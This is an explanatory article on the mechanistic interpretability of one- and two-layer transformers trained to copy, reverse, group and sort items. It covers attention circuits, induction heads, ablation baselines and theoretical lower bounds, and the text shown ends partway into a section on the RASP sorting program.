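# How two-layer transformers copy, sort and combine these operations, and what their attention patterns show

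## Two-layer transformers and the methods for finding their working parts

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of symbols, or tokens, and makes a prediction at each position. Large language models are transformers with many layers; GPT-3, for instance, has 96. Researchers also train transformers with only one or two layers on tasks such as copying, reversing or sorting a list. These small networks have no practical use. Researchers study them because they know the right answer beforehand and can write down the steps that might lead to it, which makes claims about how the networks work much easier to check.

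Work of this kind belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, much as a programmer might reconstruct source code from a compiled program. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) introduced much of the field's vocabulary in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, which analyzed transformers with at most two layers. In *Systematic Generalization and Emergent Structures in Transformers Trained on Structured Tasks*, Li and McClelland (2022) trained small transformers to copy, reverse, group and sort items with several features. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained two-layer transformers to sort plain numbers and found that networks with identical designs can learn to sort in different ways.

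### The tasks

In Li and McClelland's experiments, each item has one of five shapes, one of five colors and one of five textures, which makes 125 possible items. Each task is a rule for rearranging a list of items. Suppose circles come before squares, red comes before blue, and the input is four items of the same texture: blue circle, red square, red circle, blue square.

| Task | Rule | Correct output |
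|---|---|---|
| Copy | keep the input order | blue circle, red square, red circle, blue square |
| Reverse | invert the input order | blue square, red circle, red square, blue circle |
| Group by shape | circles first; keep the input order within each shape | blue circle, red circle, red square, blue square |
| Group by color | red first; keep the input order within each color | red square, red circle, blue circle, blue square |
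| Sort by shape | by shape, then color, then texture | red circle, blue circle, red square, blue square |
| Sort by color | by color, then shape, then texture | red circle, red square, blue circle, blue square |

Copying and reversing depend only on the order of the input, sorting depends on the features of the items, and grouping depends on both. Grouping and sorting are also multi-level tasks, meaning their rules have nested steps. For example, a network that sorts by shape has to finish with the circles before starting on the squares, and has to put the colors in the right order within each shape.

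The task in Gatmiry and colleagues' main experiments is simpler. The input is a list of distinct whole numbers, such as 7, 2, 9, 4, followed by a separator token. The network must then produce the numbers in increasing order (2, 4, 7, 9), one at a time. At each step it must find the successor of the number it has just produced, meaning the smallest larger number in the input. The gap is the difference between a number and its successor, so the gap after 4 in this example is 3.

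### From tokens to a prediction

Suppose the network has produced 2 and 4 and must next produce 7. The sequence so far is 7, 2, 9, 4, the separator, 2, 4. An embedding matrix, $W_E$, turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps 128 numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector kept at each position. All later parts of the network add their output to the residual stream.

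A layer consists of an attention layer followed by an MLP, a small feed-forward network. In a two-layer transformer the final vector at a position is therefore a sum of five terms: the embedding, the output of the first attention layer, that of the first MLP, that of the second attention layer and that of the second MLP. Because the parts combine by addition, a researcher can subtract one term and leave the others in place. (Li and McClelland's networks also recenter and rescale the vector after each addition, a step known as layer normalization, so for them the plain sum is only a first approximation.)

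Attention is the only part that moves information between positions. An attention layer contains one or more heads, which work in parallel and add their outputs together. For each position $i$, with residual vector $x_i$, a head computes a query $W_Q x_i$, a key $W_K x_i$ and a value $W_V x_i$. The score of position $j$ for position $i$ is the dot product of the query at $i$ with the key at $j$:

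$$s_{ij} = (W_Q x_i)^T (W_K x_j)$$

Most implementations divide this score by a constant that depends on the length of the query vector. The softmax function then turns the scores into proportions that sum to one:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l \le i} e^{s_{il}}}$$

The table of these proportions is the attention pattern. Finally, the head adds up the values in those proportions and multiplies the result by an output matrix:

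$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} W_V x_j$$

The restriction to $j \le i$ is the causal mask, which lets a position take in information only from itself and earlier positions. Training requires the mask because the network computes its predictions for all positions of a training sequence at once, and without it the network could copy the next token from the input instead of predicting it.

To see how the softmax behaves, suppose that, at the position that holds the output 4, the 7 in the input has a score of 3, the 9 has a score of 1, the separator has a score of 0, and everything else scores so low that its share rounds to zero. The exponentials are 20.09, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 23.80, so the attention weights are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. A two-point difference in score between the 7 and the 9 becomes a ratio of more than seven to one in weight. The head therefore passes on mostly the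 value of 7, with a little of the value of 9.

The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. In Li and McClelland's networks, the nonlinear function replaces negative numbers with zero. After the second layer, the readout uses an unembedding matrix, $W_U$, to convert the final vector into one score for each possible token, and the token with the highest score is the prediction. Li and McClelland's networks have two readouts, one for the next item or task token and one for the item's place in the order.

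### The QK and OV circuits

Four matrices define a head, but they act only in pairs, and Elhage and colleagues built their framework on this observation. The score depends on the query and key matrices only through their product:

$$s_{ij} = x_i^T (W_Q^T W_K) x_j$$

Likewise, what the head adds to the residual stream depends on the value and output matrices only through $W_O W_V$:

$$h_i = \sum_j A_{ij} (W_O W_V) x_j$$

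The QK circuit decides where the head attends. The OV circuit decides what attending there does to the output. For a head in the first layer, where the residual stream still holds only embeddings, both circuits can take the form of tables with one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary:

$$\text{QK} = W_E^T W_Q^T W_K W_E \qquad \text{OV} = W_U W_O W_V W_E$$

In a network that sorts numbers, the QK table's entry for query 4 and key 7 is the attention score that 7 receives when 4 is the current number. The OV table's entry for source 7 and output 7 is the amount by which attending to 7 raises the network's score for predicting 7. A sorting head might have a QK table that gives higher scores to numbers slightly larger than the current one, and an OV table that raises the prediction score of the number the head attends to. For a sorting network with 256 numbers, each table has about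 65,000 entries, few enough for a researcher to plot and inspect. Elhage and colleagues point out that a single table for a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion entries.

The tables have limits even in small networks. An attention weight depends on the scores of all the tokens the head can attend to, because the softmax normalizes across them, so a high entry in the QK table does not guarantee a high weight. Elhage and colleagues also studied transformers without MLPs and call the omission a major weakness, whereas the models in both sorting studies have MLPs. In the second layer, a head's input already contains the first layer's output. Elhage and colleagues describe how a first-layer head can affect a second-layer head through its queries or keys, which changes where the second head attends, or through its values, which changes what it moves. Such interactions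 are one reason researchers dispute how much an attention pattern shows by itself.

For transformers without MLPs, Elhage and colleagues propose separating the two circuits by running the network once to record every attention pattern, then running it again with those patterns fixed. The output is then a linear function of the input tokens, and any change in the second run comes only from the OV circuits.

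### Order, labels and accuracy

On its own, the dot product of a query and a key does not depend on a token's position in the sequence. If the input list is shuffled, a head in the first layer still gives each number the same weight as before when it computes the next output. Sorting distinct numbers does not require their original order, so Gatmiry and colleagues gave their networks no position information. In preliminary experiments with position information, they found more complicated algorithms that were harder to interpret. Copying, however, requires the network to reproduce the input's order.

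The usual remedy is a position encoding, a vector that depends on a token's position in the sequence and that the network adds to the token's embedding. Some encodings consist of sine and cosine values, and others are learned. Both have trouble with length generalization, which is accuracy on sequences longer than any in training. Li and McClelland trained on sequences of 5 to 25 items and tested on sequences of 26 to 50. A network that has only seen the first 25 positions has not been trained to use the encoding of the 26th.

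Their alternative, label encoding, gives each item a random whole number, with the only condition being that the numbers increase along the sequence. The four items in the example above might carry the labels 3, 11, 12 and 40, and another four-item sequence might carry 8, 9, 30 and 47. With labels drawn from a range up to 50, even short training sequences expose the network to all the labels that a 50-item sequence will use. However, labels convey order but not distance, since 11 and 12 belong to neighboring items and so do 12 and 40. The network must output each item's label along with its features, so label accuracy indicates whether it has selected the right copy when two items look the same. *Representations and Computations in Transformers That Support Generalization on Structured Tasks* (Li and McClelland, 2023), the journal version of this work, credits labels from a larger set with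 both strong length generalization and faster learning.

A network's measured accuracy depends a good deal on how researchers test it. Under teacher forcing, they supply the correct earlier outputs at every step, whatever the network predicted. Under rollout, the network continues from its own outputs. Suppose a network sorting 7, 2, 9, 4 makes a single mistake and follows 2 with 7. Under teacher forcing, it next receives the correct 4, predicts 7, then 9, and gets three of the four numbers right. Under rollout, it next receives its own 7 and predicts 9. Because it has skipped the 4, the 7 and 9 are each one place early, and only the first number is correct.

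A second choice is whether to score individual tokens or whole sequences. Token-level accuracy is the share of output tokens that are correct, and sequence-level accuracy is the share of sequences without any error. If a network gets each token right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete only about 60% of 50-token sequences without a mistake. At 80% per token, it will complete fewer than 3% of 16-token sequences. A network can therefore get most tokens right and still have a sequence-level accuracy near zero. Li and McClelland report both measures, along with the share of sequences in which more than 95% of tokens are correct. They also give partial credit for items, so two correct features out of three count as two thirds. Unless they state otherwise, their results come from the point in training at which each network's accuracy on the longer test sequences was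 highest, which probably inflates the results somewhat.

### Finding the parts that a task requires

The most direct way to learn how many layers and attention heads a task requires is to train networks with fewer and fewer of them. Each design is labeled by the number of heads in each layer, so [1,4] has one head in the first attention layer and four in the second, and [2] is a one-layer network with two heads. Li and McClelland kept the total number of learnable parameters comparable across designs so that a second layer wouldn't help merely by adding parameters. This is why, in the single-task experiments, their one-layer networks have wider embeddings (184 numbers) than their two-layer networks (128).

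If a small network learns the task, then its design can solve the task and training can find a solution. Failure to learn is much weaker evidence that the design can't solve it, because training starts from random weights and can miss a solution that exists. Li and McClelland trained four [4,1] networks on all six tasks. On longer sequences, the networks' average item accuracy was 77.9%, with a standard deviation of 22.2 percentage points. They shared one design and differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights, so a lack of capacity cannot explain why some did much worse than others.

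Gatmiry and colleagues provide a cleaner case. Some of their trained networks show that a single attention layer can sort distinct numbers. But when they trained 50 four-layer networks with the same scale of starting weights in every layer, none could sort with its first attention layer alone. When they halved the starting scale of the later layers, 14 of the 50 could. The one-layer solution was available to all of these networks, so the change in scale affected whether the networks learned it.

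Establishing what a design can or cannot express therefore requires an argument that does not depend on training. One way to show that a design can perform a task is to write the weights by hand. A set of exercises in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a companion to Elhage and colleagues' framework, teaches readers to do this for heads that attend to the previous token or repeat earlier text. Showing that a design cannot perform a task requires an argument from the structure of the task. For instance, Gatmiry and colleagues argue that one attention layer without position encodings cannot sort a list with duplicates, because the network would have to track how many copies of each number it has left to output.

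### Intervening on a trained network

Ablation instead starts with the full trained network. Researchers remove a part and measure what fails. Gatmiry and colleagues remove an attention layer by setting its output to zero, then recompute the accuracy on whole sequences. If the network still sorts, the remaining parts are sufficient. If it fails, this network, with its other weights unchanged, depends on the removed part. Neither outcome shows what the part does. The test also requires a network that can do the task, so Gatmiry and colleagues exclude seeds whose networks never learned to sort.

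When two heads can do the same job, removing either one leaves accuracy intact, so a researcher who removes heads one at a time may conclude that neither matters. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested ways to find backup heads, which take over when the main heads are removed. The test used GPT-2 small on a task in which the model must complete a sentence with the right name. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a ranking based on single removals scored between 0.60 and 0.75, while a ranking that takes joint removals into account scored between 0.94 and 0.97.

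A drop in accuracy can also mislead, since removing almost anything from a network does some damage. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) therefore compared removing a circuit (a set of components that appears to carry out a task) with removing a random set of the same size and composition. In five language models, removing a circuit made up of heads and MLPs usually did more damage than removing the random set. But removing the circuit for one task hurt performance on that task only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points more than removing the circuit for another, depending on the method of finding circuits, so the parts were necessary but not specific to the task. A two-layer network with one head per layer has too few parts for random controls, so the natural comparison is between its two attention layers.

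Li and McClelland intervene at a finer level, on individual attention weights. They keep the weights on chosen tokens and set all the others to zero. If a network still sorts when its second layer can attend only to the correct next item, that layer did not need to attend to other items. This shows which positions are sufficient, but the information used could still come from other positions, because the first layer may already have copied it into the vectors that the second layer reads.

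Li and McClelland set weights to zero after the softmax, so the remaining weights are not rescaled to sum to 1. In the numerical example, deleting the weight on 7 leaves 0.11 and 0.04, which sum to about 0.16. The head loses the content of the token it weighted most, and its output also shrinks. If the 7 had been excluded before the softmax, the remaining weights would have been 0.73 and 0.27, and the head would have passed on a full-sized mixture of the wrong tokens. A network could fail in either case, but for different reasons.

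Gatmiry and colleagues redirect attention instead of removing it. They force a head to attend to a token of their choice and record how often the network's prediction changes to that token, which they call the hijack success rate. If the current number is 4, the correct answer is 7, and forcing attention onto 9 makes the network answer 9, then attention at that point controls the output. The first attention layer's output reaches the prediction both directly and through the second attention layer, so to test the first layer they changed only the direct route and left the second layer's input unchanged.

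Redirection is stronger evidence than removal because it shows that a part can steer the answer in a predictable direction, while removal shows only that the network breaks without the part. But redirection creates situations that seldom occur otherwise. The first attention layer in these networks typically spreads its weight over two or three tokens, so in a related experiment, Gatmiry and colleagues checked that their findings about the second layer held when they split the first layer's attention equally among two, three or four tokens.

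Other methods examine the network's vectors without changing the network. Li and McClelland took the dot products between the embeddings of different features to see whether shapes that are neighbors in the sort order also have similar vectors. They also used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, so that vectors with many dimensions can be plotted in two. For each layer and task, they averaged the vector for each of the 25 combinations of shape and color over 200 sequences and plotted the results. If the points cluster by shape, information about shape is prominent in the layer's output. Later parts of the network may not use that information, however, and the plot doesn't show structure in the directions it leaves out. The axes of different plots also may not correspond, because each layer and task is analyzed separately. Such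 plots are useful for forming hypotheses, which researchers then have to test with an intervention.

### What to put in place of a removed part

Zero is an arbitrary value to substitute for the output of a removed part. Suppose that one number in a head's output varies between 4 and 6 depending on the input, with an average of 5. The later layers have adapted to receiving something close to 5. Setting the number to zero removes both the information in its variation and a constant that the later layers rely on, so the network may fail even if it had no use for the information. Mean ablation replaces the number with its average, which removes only the variation. Resampling replaces it with the value that the same head produced on some other input, say 5.7. The later layers have handled this value before, although perhaps never in combination with the rest of the current input.

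The choice of replacement values can decide the outcome. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), language models with at least 410 million parameters fell below 0.4% accuracy when zeros replaced 71–95% of the connections between their components. With averages instead, the circuits retained an accuracy of 0.14 to 0.68 on the kind of input from which the researchers had extracted them. With resampled values, circuits seemed to work slightly better on the inputs they came from. This effect was statistically significant in every model, but it disappeared with zeros and was not significant in any model with averages, so the apparent specialization came from the resampled values.

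Mean ablation has also been criticized. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) repeats three objections from earlier work: averages can push a network into states it never enters on its own, they can affect its performance unpredictably, and they remove variation it may depend on. The paper still uses mean ablation, on the grounds that a stricter test with values from the full training distribution proved much harder to satisfy and that the loss is tolerable. Sometimes the choice makes little difference. Li and Subramani's conclusions held when they repeated their experiments with averages instead of zeros.

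Both sorting studies ablate by setting outputs to zero, which makes a success easier to interpret than a failure. If a network still sorts perfectly with the output of its second attention layer set to zero, the choice of baseline hardly matters, because zero is the harsher test. If accuracy collapses, the second layer may have supplied essential information, or the rest of the network may only have depended on a constant that the layer normally adds. Mean ablation or resampling would help to separate these explanations. The hijack experiment also helps because it sets no output to zero, so a missing constant cannot explain why the network's answer follows the token to which the researchers redirect its attention.

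## Copying: when one layer is enough and when two are needed

Researchers use the word "copying" for two different problems. In one, the network receives a complete list with each item's position marked, and it must output the list again. In the other, nothing marks the order. The network reads a sequence in which a pattern has begun to repeat, and it must continue the pattern by finding what followed the current token earlier. A small one-layer network can solve the first problem, but the second requires either two layers or a single layer whose size grows with the length of the sequence.

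### Copying a list with labels

Li and McClelland trained separate networks, each with one layer and one head, to copy or to reverse sequences, using random increasing labels to mark the order of the items. On sequences of 26 to 50 items, longer than any in training, the copying networks got 99.03% of item features and 100.00% of labels right, and the reversing networks got 99.75% and 100.00%. These are token-level averages over four random seeds, with standard deviations of at most 0.41 percentage points.

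The labels probably explain why one layer is enough. Suppose the input items carry the labels 3, 11, 12 and 40, and the network has just output the item labeled 11. That item and its label are now the newest token, so the query at that position already contains the label 11. The next item to copy has the smallest label above 11, which is 12, so copying amounts to finding the successor among the labels. When reversing the list, the next item has the largest label below 11, which is 3. One head can do either job if its QK circuit compares labels and its OV circuit passes on the features and label of the item it attends to. The end-of-sequence token provides the first query, which must select the smallest label for copying and the largest for reversing.

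This account is an inference from the encoding, since the 2022 paper reports the accuracy of these one-layer networks but not their attention patterns. The errors are consistent with it, because the labels were right to within rounding. The networks therefore almost always found the correct item, and the remaining errors came from reading out its features. Two-layer networks that sort by shape, color and texture made more errors on labels than on features, as expected if the features determine the order.

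The encoding may also explain why accuracy held up on longer lists. A 50-item list uses nearly every label, so the next label is almost always one higher than the current one. In a 25-item training list, the next label is one higher about half the time. The longest test lists therefore consist mostly of comparisons the network made many times in training.

### Continuing a repeated pattern

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) define the induction heads task exactly in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*. At each position, the network must find the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token and output the token that came right after it. If the current token has not occurred before, the network must output a special symbol. For example, after "A B C A", the correct output is B.

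The task takes its name from the induction head, an attention head that Elhage and colleagues found in small language models without MLPs. An induction head attends to the token that came after an earlier copy of the current token. Elhage and colleagues found that such heads develop only in models with at least two attention layers, because the second layer depends on work that the first has already done. On "A B C A", the circuit works as follows:

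1. A head in the first layer attends from each position to the one before it and adds a representation of that earlier token to the residual stream. Position 2 now holds two pieces of information, that its own token is B and that the token before it was A.
2. In the second layer, the query at the last position represents the current token, A. The keys represent each position's predecessor. The query matches the key at position 2.
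3. The second-layer head attends to position 2, and its OV circuit copies that position's own token, which raises the prediction score of B.

| Position | Token | Predecessor, written by the first layer | Match with the query A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | no |
| 2 | B | A | yes |
| 3 | C | B | no |
| 4 (current) | A | C | no |

Once B is added to the sequence, the same steps lead to C, because B is the token before position 3. The circuit depends only on whether two tokens are the same, so it works on pairs of tokens that never occurred together in training.

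In a single attention layer, the key at position 2 contains B and perhaps the position number, but nothing about the A that came before. The score between the query A and the key B is therefore the same whatever came before B. Elhage and colleagues show that one-layer transformers without MLPs instead combine simple statistics about which token tends to follow which with skip-trigrams, which are rules such as "if A occurred anywhere earlier and the current token is B, raise the score of C". The weights store these rules for particular tokens, so the rules can reflect common combinations in the training data but cannot learn a new pairing from the sequence.

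### Why the layers must share a subspace

For the match in step 2 to work, the second layer has to read what the first layer wrote. Suppose the first-layer head puts all its weight on the previous token, and ignore layer normalization. The second-layer score of position $j$ for position $i$ then contains the term

$$x_i^T \,(W_Q^T W_K)^{(2)}\,(W_O W_V)^{(1)}\, x_{j-1}$$

where the superscripts give the layer and each $x$ is a token's embedding. The first layer's OV circuit turns the predecessor $x_{j-1}$ into a message at position $j$, and the second layer's QK circuit compares this message with the current token $x_i$. If the product of the two circuits is roughly a multiple of the identity matrix, the term is proportional to $x_i^T x_{j-1}$. For embeddings of similar length, that dot product is largest when the two tokens are the same. Elhage and colleagues call such products virtual weights,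 because they describe a direct connection between two layers that exists only through the residual stream.

The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions even in small models, and a single head typically reads from and writes to a much smaller subspace. This lets several heads use the same stream without interfering. But if the first head writes the predecessor into directions that the second head's keys don't read from, the product above is close to zero and the match fails, however well the first head finds the previous token.

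The second head must also distinguish "the token here is A" from "the token before this one was A". If it confused the two, the last position in "A B C A" would attend to the first A instead of to B. A natural solution is for the first head to write the previous token into directions that the tokens' own embeddings barely use, and for the second head to compute its keys from those directions.

### How the circuit emerges in training

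Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, measured this fit between layers while a network learned to continue patterns. The network had two attention layers with one head each and no MLPs. Each training sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 64. It contained a random segment of 10 to 19 tokens, a later copy of that segment, and random tokens around both. Some tokens were much more common than others. The researchers scored predictions on the second copy. They also ran a harder test with 25-token segments, in which all tokens were equally common, so a network could not do well by knowing which tokens were frequent.

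The network first learned to predict common tokens, which reduced its error on sequences like those in training but not on the harder test. Around 2,000 training steps, both errors dropped sharply. A one-layer network with the same training data learned only to predict common tokens.

Two measures of fit between the layers jumped at about the same time. The first measures how far the average diagonal entry is above the average entry overall in the product of the second layer's QK circuit and the first layer's OV circuit. A high value means the product resembles a multiple of the identity matrix. The second, subspace matching, takes the subspace spanned by the ten main directions that the first layer writes to and the subspace spanned by the ten that the second layer reads from, then finds the highest cosine similarity between a direction in one and a direction in the other. Before the transition,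 the two subspaces were about as poorly aligned as in a random network.

Song and colleagues also tested what each layer had learned. The first-layer head attended to the previous token even in sequences of completely random tokens, so it relied on position, not content. To test the second layer, they removed the position information and found that each token's embedding increasingly matched itself best. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that two layers with one head each and no MLPs are sufficient for an induction head. Its construction has the same division of labor, with the first layer needing only relative position and the second only the similarity between tokens.

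Timing alone does not establish that the match between subspaces caused the improvement. Interventions on large pretrained models, which contain many previous-token heads and induction heads, provide stronger evidence. Song and colleagues found that swapping QK circuits among induction heads barely affected the models' ability to copy, but replacing them with the QK circuits of randomly chosen heads made copying much worse. They then estimated a single subspace that the induction heads share, with 50 directions in GPT-2 and a twentieth of the available dimensions in other models. Restricting a quarter of all attention heads to this subspace reduced accuracy only slightly, whereas removing the subspace from those heads reduced it greatly.

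If the first layer matters only because the second layer reads its output, then removing its direct effect on the prediction should do little harm. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) tested this in two-layer networks, on a task that requires information from the context, by removing the first-layer heads' direct contribution to the output while keeping the second layer's original attention patterns and values. Accuracy fell by 0.01 percentage points, to 99.98%. Earlier in training, the same heads did improve predictions directly, perhaps through skip-trigrams. In these networks, too, the sudden drop in loss (the error that training minimizes) coincided with the formation of induction circuits.

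The network also needs varied training data to learn the general rule. Song and colleagues repeated their experiment with segments drawn from a fixed pool instead of new ones each time. As the pool shrank from 1,000 to 750 segments, the network needed more steps to learn the rule. With fewer than 740, it did not learn it within 20,000 steps. Networks trained on small pools could still memorize the segments and make few errors on familiar data, but their attention patterns looked very different from those of networks that had learned to copy. Good accuracy on data like the training set is therefore weak evidence that a network has formed an induction circuit.

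### A lower bound for one layer

Sanford and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer needs to be large to continue patterns in long sequences. Its size, defined as the number of heads $h$ times the embedding dimension $m$ times the bits of precision $p$, must grow at least in proportion to the sequence length $n$.

Their proof turns the network into a way of sending messages. Alice has a list of $k$ bits, such as 1, 0, 1, 1. Bob knows which one he needs, say the third. Alice may send Bob one message, but Bob cannot tell her which bit he wants, so her message has to contain at least $k$ bits of information. Now they build a sequence together. In front of each of Alice's bits, Bob places a 0, except that he places a question mark in front of the bit he needs. A final question mark ends the sequence:

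$$0\;\;1\;\;0\;\;0\;\;?\;\;1\;\;0\;\;1\;\;?$$

A network that solves the induction task must output the token that came after the earlier question mark, which is the bit Bob wants.

In a one-layer network, what a token contributes to the last position depends only on the token itself, its position, and the final question mark. Alice knows all of these for her own bits. For each head, she can add up her tokens' contributions and send Bob the total, which takes roughly $m$ numbers of $p$ bits each. Bob adds the contributions of his own tokens and computes the network's answer. The whole message has at most $Chmp$ bits, where $C$ is a constant, and it must have at least $k$. Since $n = 2k + 1$,

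$$hmp \ge \frac{k}{C} = \frac{n-1}{2C}$$

The result holds for any position encoding and any function after the attention layer, so a better MLP doesn't help. Adding a second attention layer helps because the first layer can mix Bob's marker into the vector at the position of Alice's bit, so Alice can no longer compute her tokens' contributions by herself. Two layers need only a fixed number of heads and a fixed embedding dimension, with precision that grows in proportion to $\log n$.

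Labels make a difference because this argument depends on Alice knowing the final query. Without labels, she knows it because it is always a question mark, so she can compute her total. In a labeled list, the final query contains the label of the last item the network output, and that label identifies the bit Bob needs. Alice doesn't know the label, so she would have to prepare a separate total for each possible label. The lower bound for pattern continuation therefore doesn't apply to Li and McClelland's task, and their one-layer networks don't contradict it.

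The bound also doesn't fully explain why Song and colleagues' one-layer network failed. It describes how size must grow with sequence length, up to an unspecified constant, and their sequences had only 64 tokens. A single head with 64 dimensions and 16 bits of precision already has a size of 1,024. A one-layer network of moderate size might be able to solve the task at that length, in which case training failed to find the solution.

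Later theory has kept the one-layer limit and extended what two layers can do. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) gives explicit constructions for induction heads and notes that one-layer transformers face a similar limit in recognizing strings of correctly nested brackets. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) covers induction heads of order $k$, which match the last $k$ tokens. In "A B C D B E A B", a head of order 1 looks for the most recent earlier B, which was followed by E. A head of order 2 looks for an earlier A B, which was followed by C. Earlier constructions with one head per layer needed three layers to do this for every $k$, and *What One Cannot, Two Can* proves that two layers are enough.

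### Copying an answer to a matching question

*What Can Transformer Learn with Varying Depth?* (Chen and Zou, 2024) studies a task similar to pattern continuation. The network reads pairs of questions and answers, then one of the questions again, as in "A=1B=2A=", and must output the matching answer, here 1. The pairings change from sequence to sequence, so memorizing them does not help.

Their impossibility proof takes a different route. It mainly concerns attention that uses ReLU, which replaces negative scores with zero, in place of the softmax. Consider these two pairs of sequences:

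| Sequences | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| A=1B=2A= and B=2A=1A= | 1 |
| A=2B=1A= and B=1A=2A= | 2 |

Both rows contain the same tokens at each position, but in different combinations. With ReLU attention, a token's contribution to the last position does not depend on the other tokens in the list, so the outputs in each row add up to the same total. But the network would have to favor 1 in both sequences of the upper row and 2 in both sequences of the lower row, so the totals would differ. Adding heads does not help, because the argument applies to each head. The proof assumes a network without MLPs. For softmax attention, Chen and Zou prove the result only for a single head.

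They also prove that two layers with one head each can solve the task. The first layer uses copying to gather a question and its answer at one position, and the second finds the position whose question matches the final one. In training, one-layer networks did no better than random guessing, while two-layer networks learned the task given enough steps.

The attention maps of a trained two-layer network resemble this construction. On "A=1B=2A=", the first layer copies the answer 1 to the next position, which originally held B, and copies the last A to the final position, which holds an equals sign. In the second layer, the final position attends strongly to the position now containing the 1, and the network answers 1. The second layer's map makes sense only together with the first layer's, because on its own it shows attention going to B and might suggest that the network was looking up the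 wrong question. Chen and Zou illustrate the mechanism with example sequences and do not intervene on the attention weights, so their maps support the copy-then-match account without ruling out others.

### Copying step by step without labels

A network can also copy a complete list when it has ordinary position encodings and no labels. In *Iteration Head*, Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer networks with one head per layer on lists of 1 to 32 bits, with an end-of-input token between the list and the output. Without labels, the network had to account for the list's length $L$, which varied. To output item $t$, it has to attend from position $L + t$ to the position exactly $L$ earlier. At position 6, for example, it needs the third item of a three-item list but the second item of a four-item list.

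The network solved this by working out where it was in the list. The first-layer head attended to the end-of-input token, which is at position $L + 1$, and brought that position's encoding to the current position. The MLP then combined the two positions:

$$(L + t) - (L + 1) + 1 = t$$

The second-layer head used the result to attend to position $t$ and retrieve the item there. Cabannes and colleagues call this circuit an iteration head because it steps through the input one item at a time. Unlike an induction head, which compares tokens, it compares positions. Its attention patterns hardly changed when the researchers varied the bits in the list.

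Interventions confirmed that the network relied on these two patterns. Accuracy remained perfect when only the expected attention weights were kept, but fell almost to chance when either the first head's attention to the end-of-input token or the second head's attention to position $t$ was set to zero.

In another experiment, Cabannes and colleagues took a network that had learned to copy and retrained only its second MLP on parity, the task of outputting whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. The network reached 100% accuracy in fewer than 20 passes through the training data. The attention layers that retrieved each bit for copying could also retrieve it for parity, so only the final computation had to change.

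Two-layer networks can also learn a different circuit. With small embeddings, the second layer had trouble finding position $t$, and some networks developed a shortcut. Their first layer stored each input item's predecessor alongside the item itself, so the second layer could recover either one by attending only to even positions. The network then had to distinguish only half as many positions.

Cabannes and colleagues compared one and two layers on other tasks, but not on copying. Two layers did clearly better on a task where each output is a polynomial function of the previous output and the next input. On parity, a one-layer network also learned to produce the correct steps, but by some other method. For copying, the example of position 6 suggests that a single layer would have difficulty, because the query at that position is the same whether the list has three items or four. A large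 enough layer might still collect several candidate items and use its MLP to select the right one.

### Training plateaus

Some networks improve suddenly after a plateau, a long period with little progress. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) looked for common causes across several tasks, including copying and reversing a list. On most of them, the networks learned an easy part of the answer during the plateau, such as the first output token. On copying and reversing, the networks produced repetitive sequences, and the plateau was too brief to usefully describe them as having partly solved the task.

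The evidence on causes comes from another task, in which each output is the sum of two neighboring inputs, modulo 17. The network had one layer, one head and no softmax in its attention. Its outputs became highly repetitive within about 50 steps. Between steps 50 and 150, its loss barely fell while it gradually directed more attention to the correct inputs. Gopalani and Hu's experiments showed that learning where to attend was the main bottleneck. When they multiplied the attention on the correct inputs by 10 from the start, the network learned faster. Multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 delayed learning. Starting with embeddings and attention weights from a fully trained network removed this plateau in the loss, while starting with a trained MLP did not.

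If the same bottleneck operates in copying, the length of the plateau should depend on how hard the correct attention pattern is to learn. In lists of fixed length, such as those in Gopalani and Hu's main experiments, each output position always depends on the same input position, whether the network copies the list or reverses it. One layer can learn that directly. An induction circuit requires a first-layer head that finds the previous token and a second-layer head that reads its output, and neither head is much use for continuing a pattern without the other. This difference would fit the brief plateaus in list copying and the abrupt change at around 2,000 steps in Song and colleagues' network. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two studies used different networks and training settings. A fixed attention pattern also can't fully explain a brief plateau, because the modular sum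 has a brief plateau too, even though most of its outputs require the network to combine two inputs by addition.

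## Sorting with one attention layer

Li and McClelland's one-layer copying networks probably find each next item by looking for the smallest label above the current one. Sorting distinct numbers requires the same search over the numbers themselves, so one attention layer should be enough. Several groups have trained one-layer networks that sort plain numbers almost perfectly, but Li and McClelland's one-layer networks could not sort items by several features. These results are the baseline for judging what a second layer adds.

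In some networks, the head picks out the next number. In others, it attends almost equally to the whole list, and the sorting happens in what the head adds to the output.

### A two-layer program for sorting

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, introduced RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language. The operations of this programming language correspond to the parts of a transformer, so a RASP program for a task also gives a number of layers and heads that should be enough for it. Two operations together describe an attention head:

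- *Select* compares every pair of positions and marks the pairs that meet a condition, such as "the number there is smaller than the number here". The result is an attention pattern with equal weight on every marked position.
- *Aggregate* averages the values at the marked positions.

Operations that act on one position at a time correspond to the MLP. A *select* that depends on the result of an earlier *aggregate* needs a head in a later layer.

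The networks in this study have no causal mask, so every position can attend to the whole list. They output the sorted list all at once, with the smallest item at the first position. The RASP program for this task has two steps. First, it ranks each item by counting the items smaller than it. It also counts any equal items that come earlier in the list, so no two items share a rank. Second, for each output position, it selects the item whose rank matches that position and copies it there.

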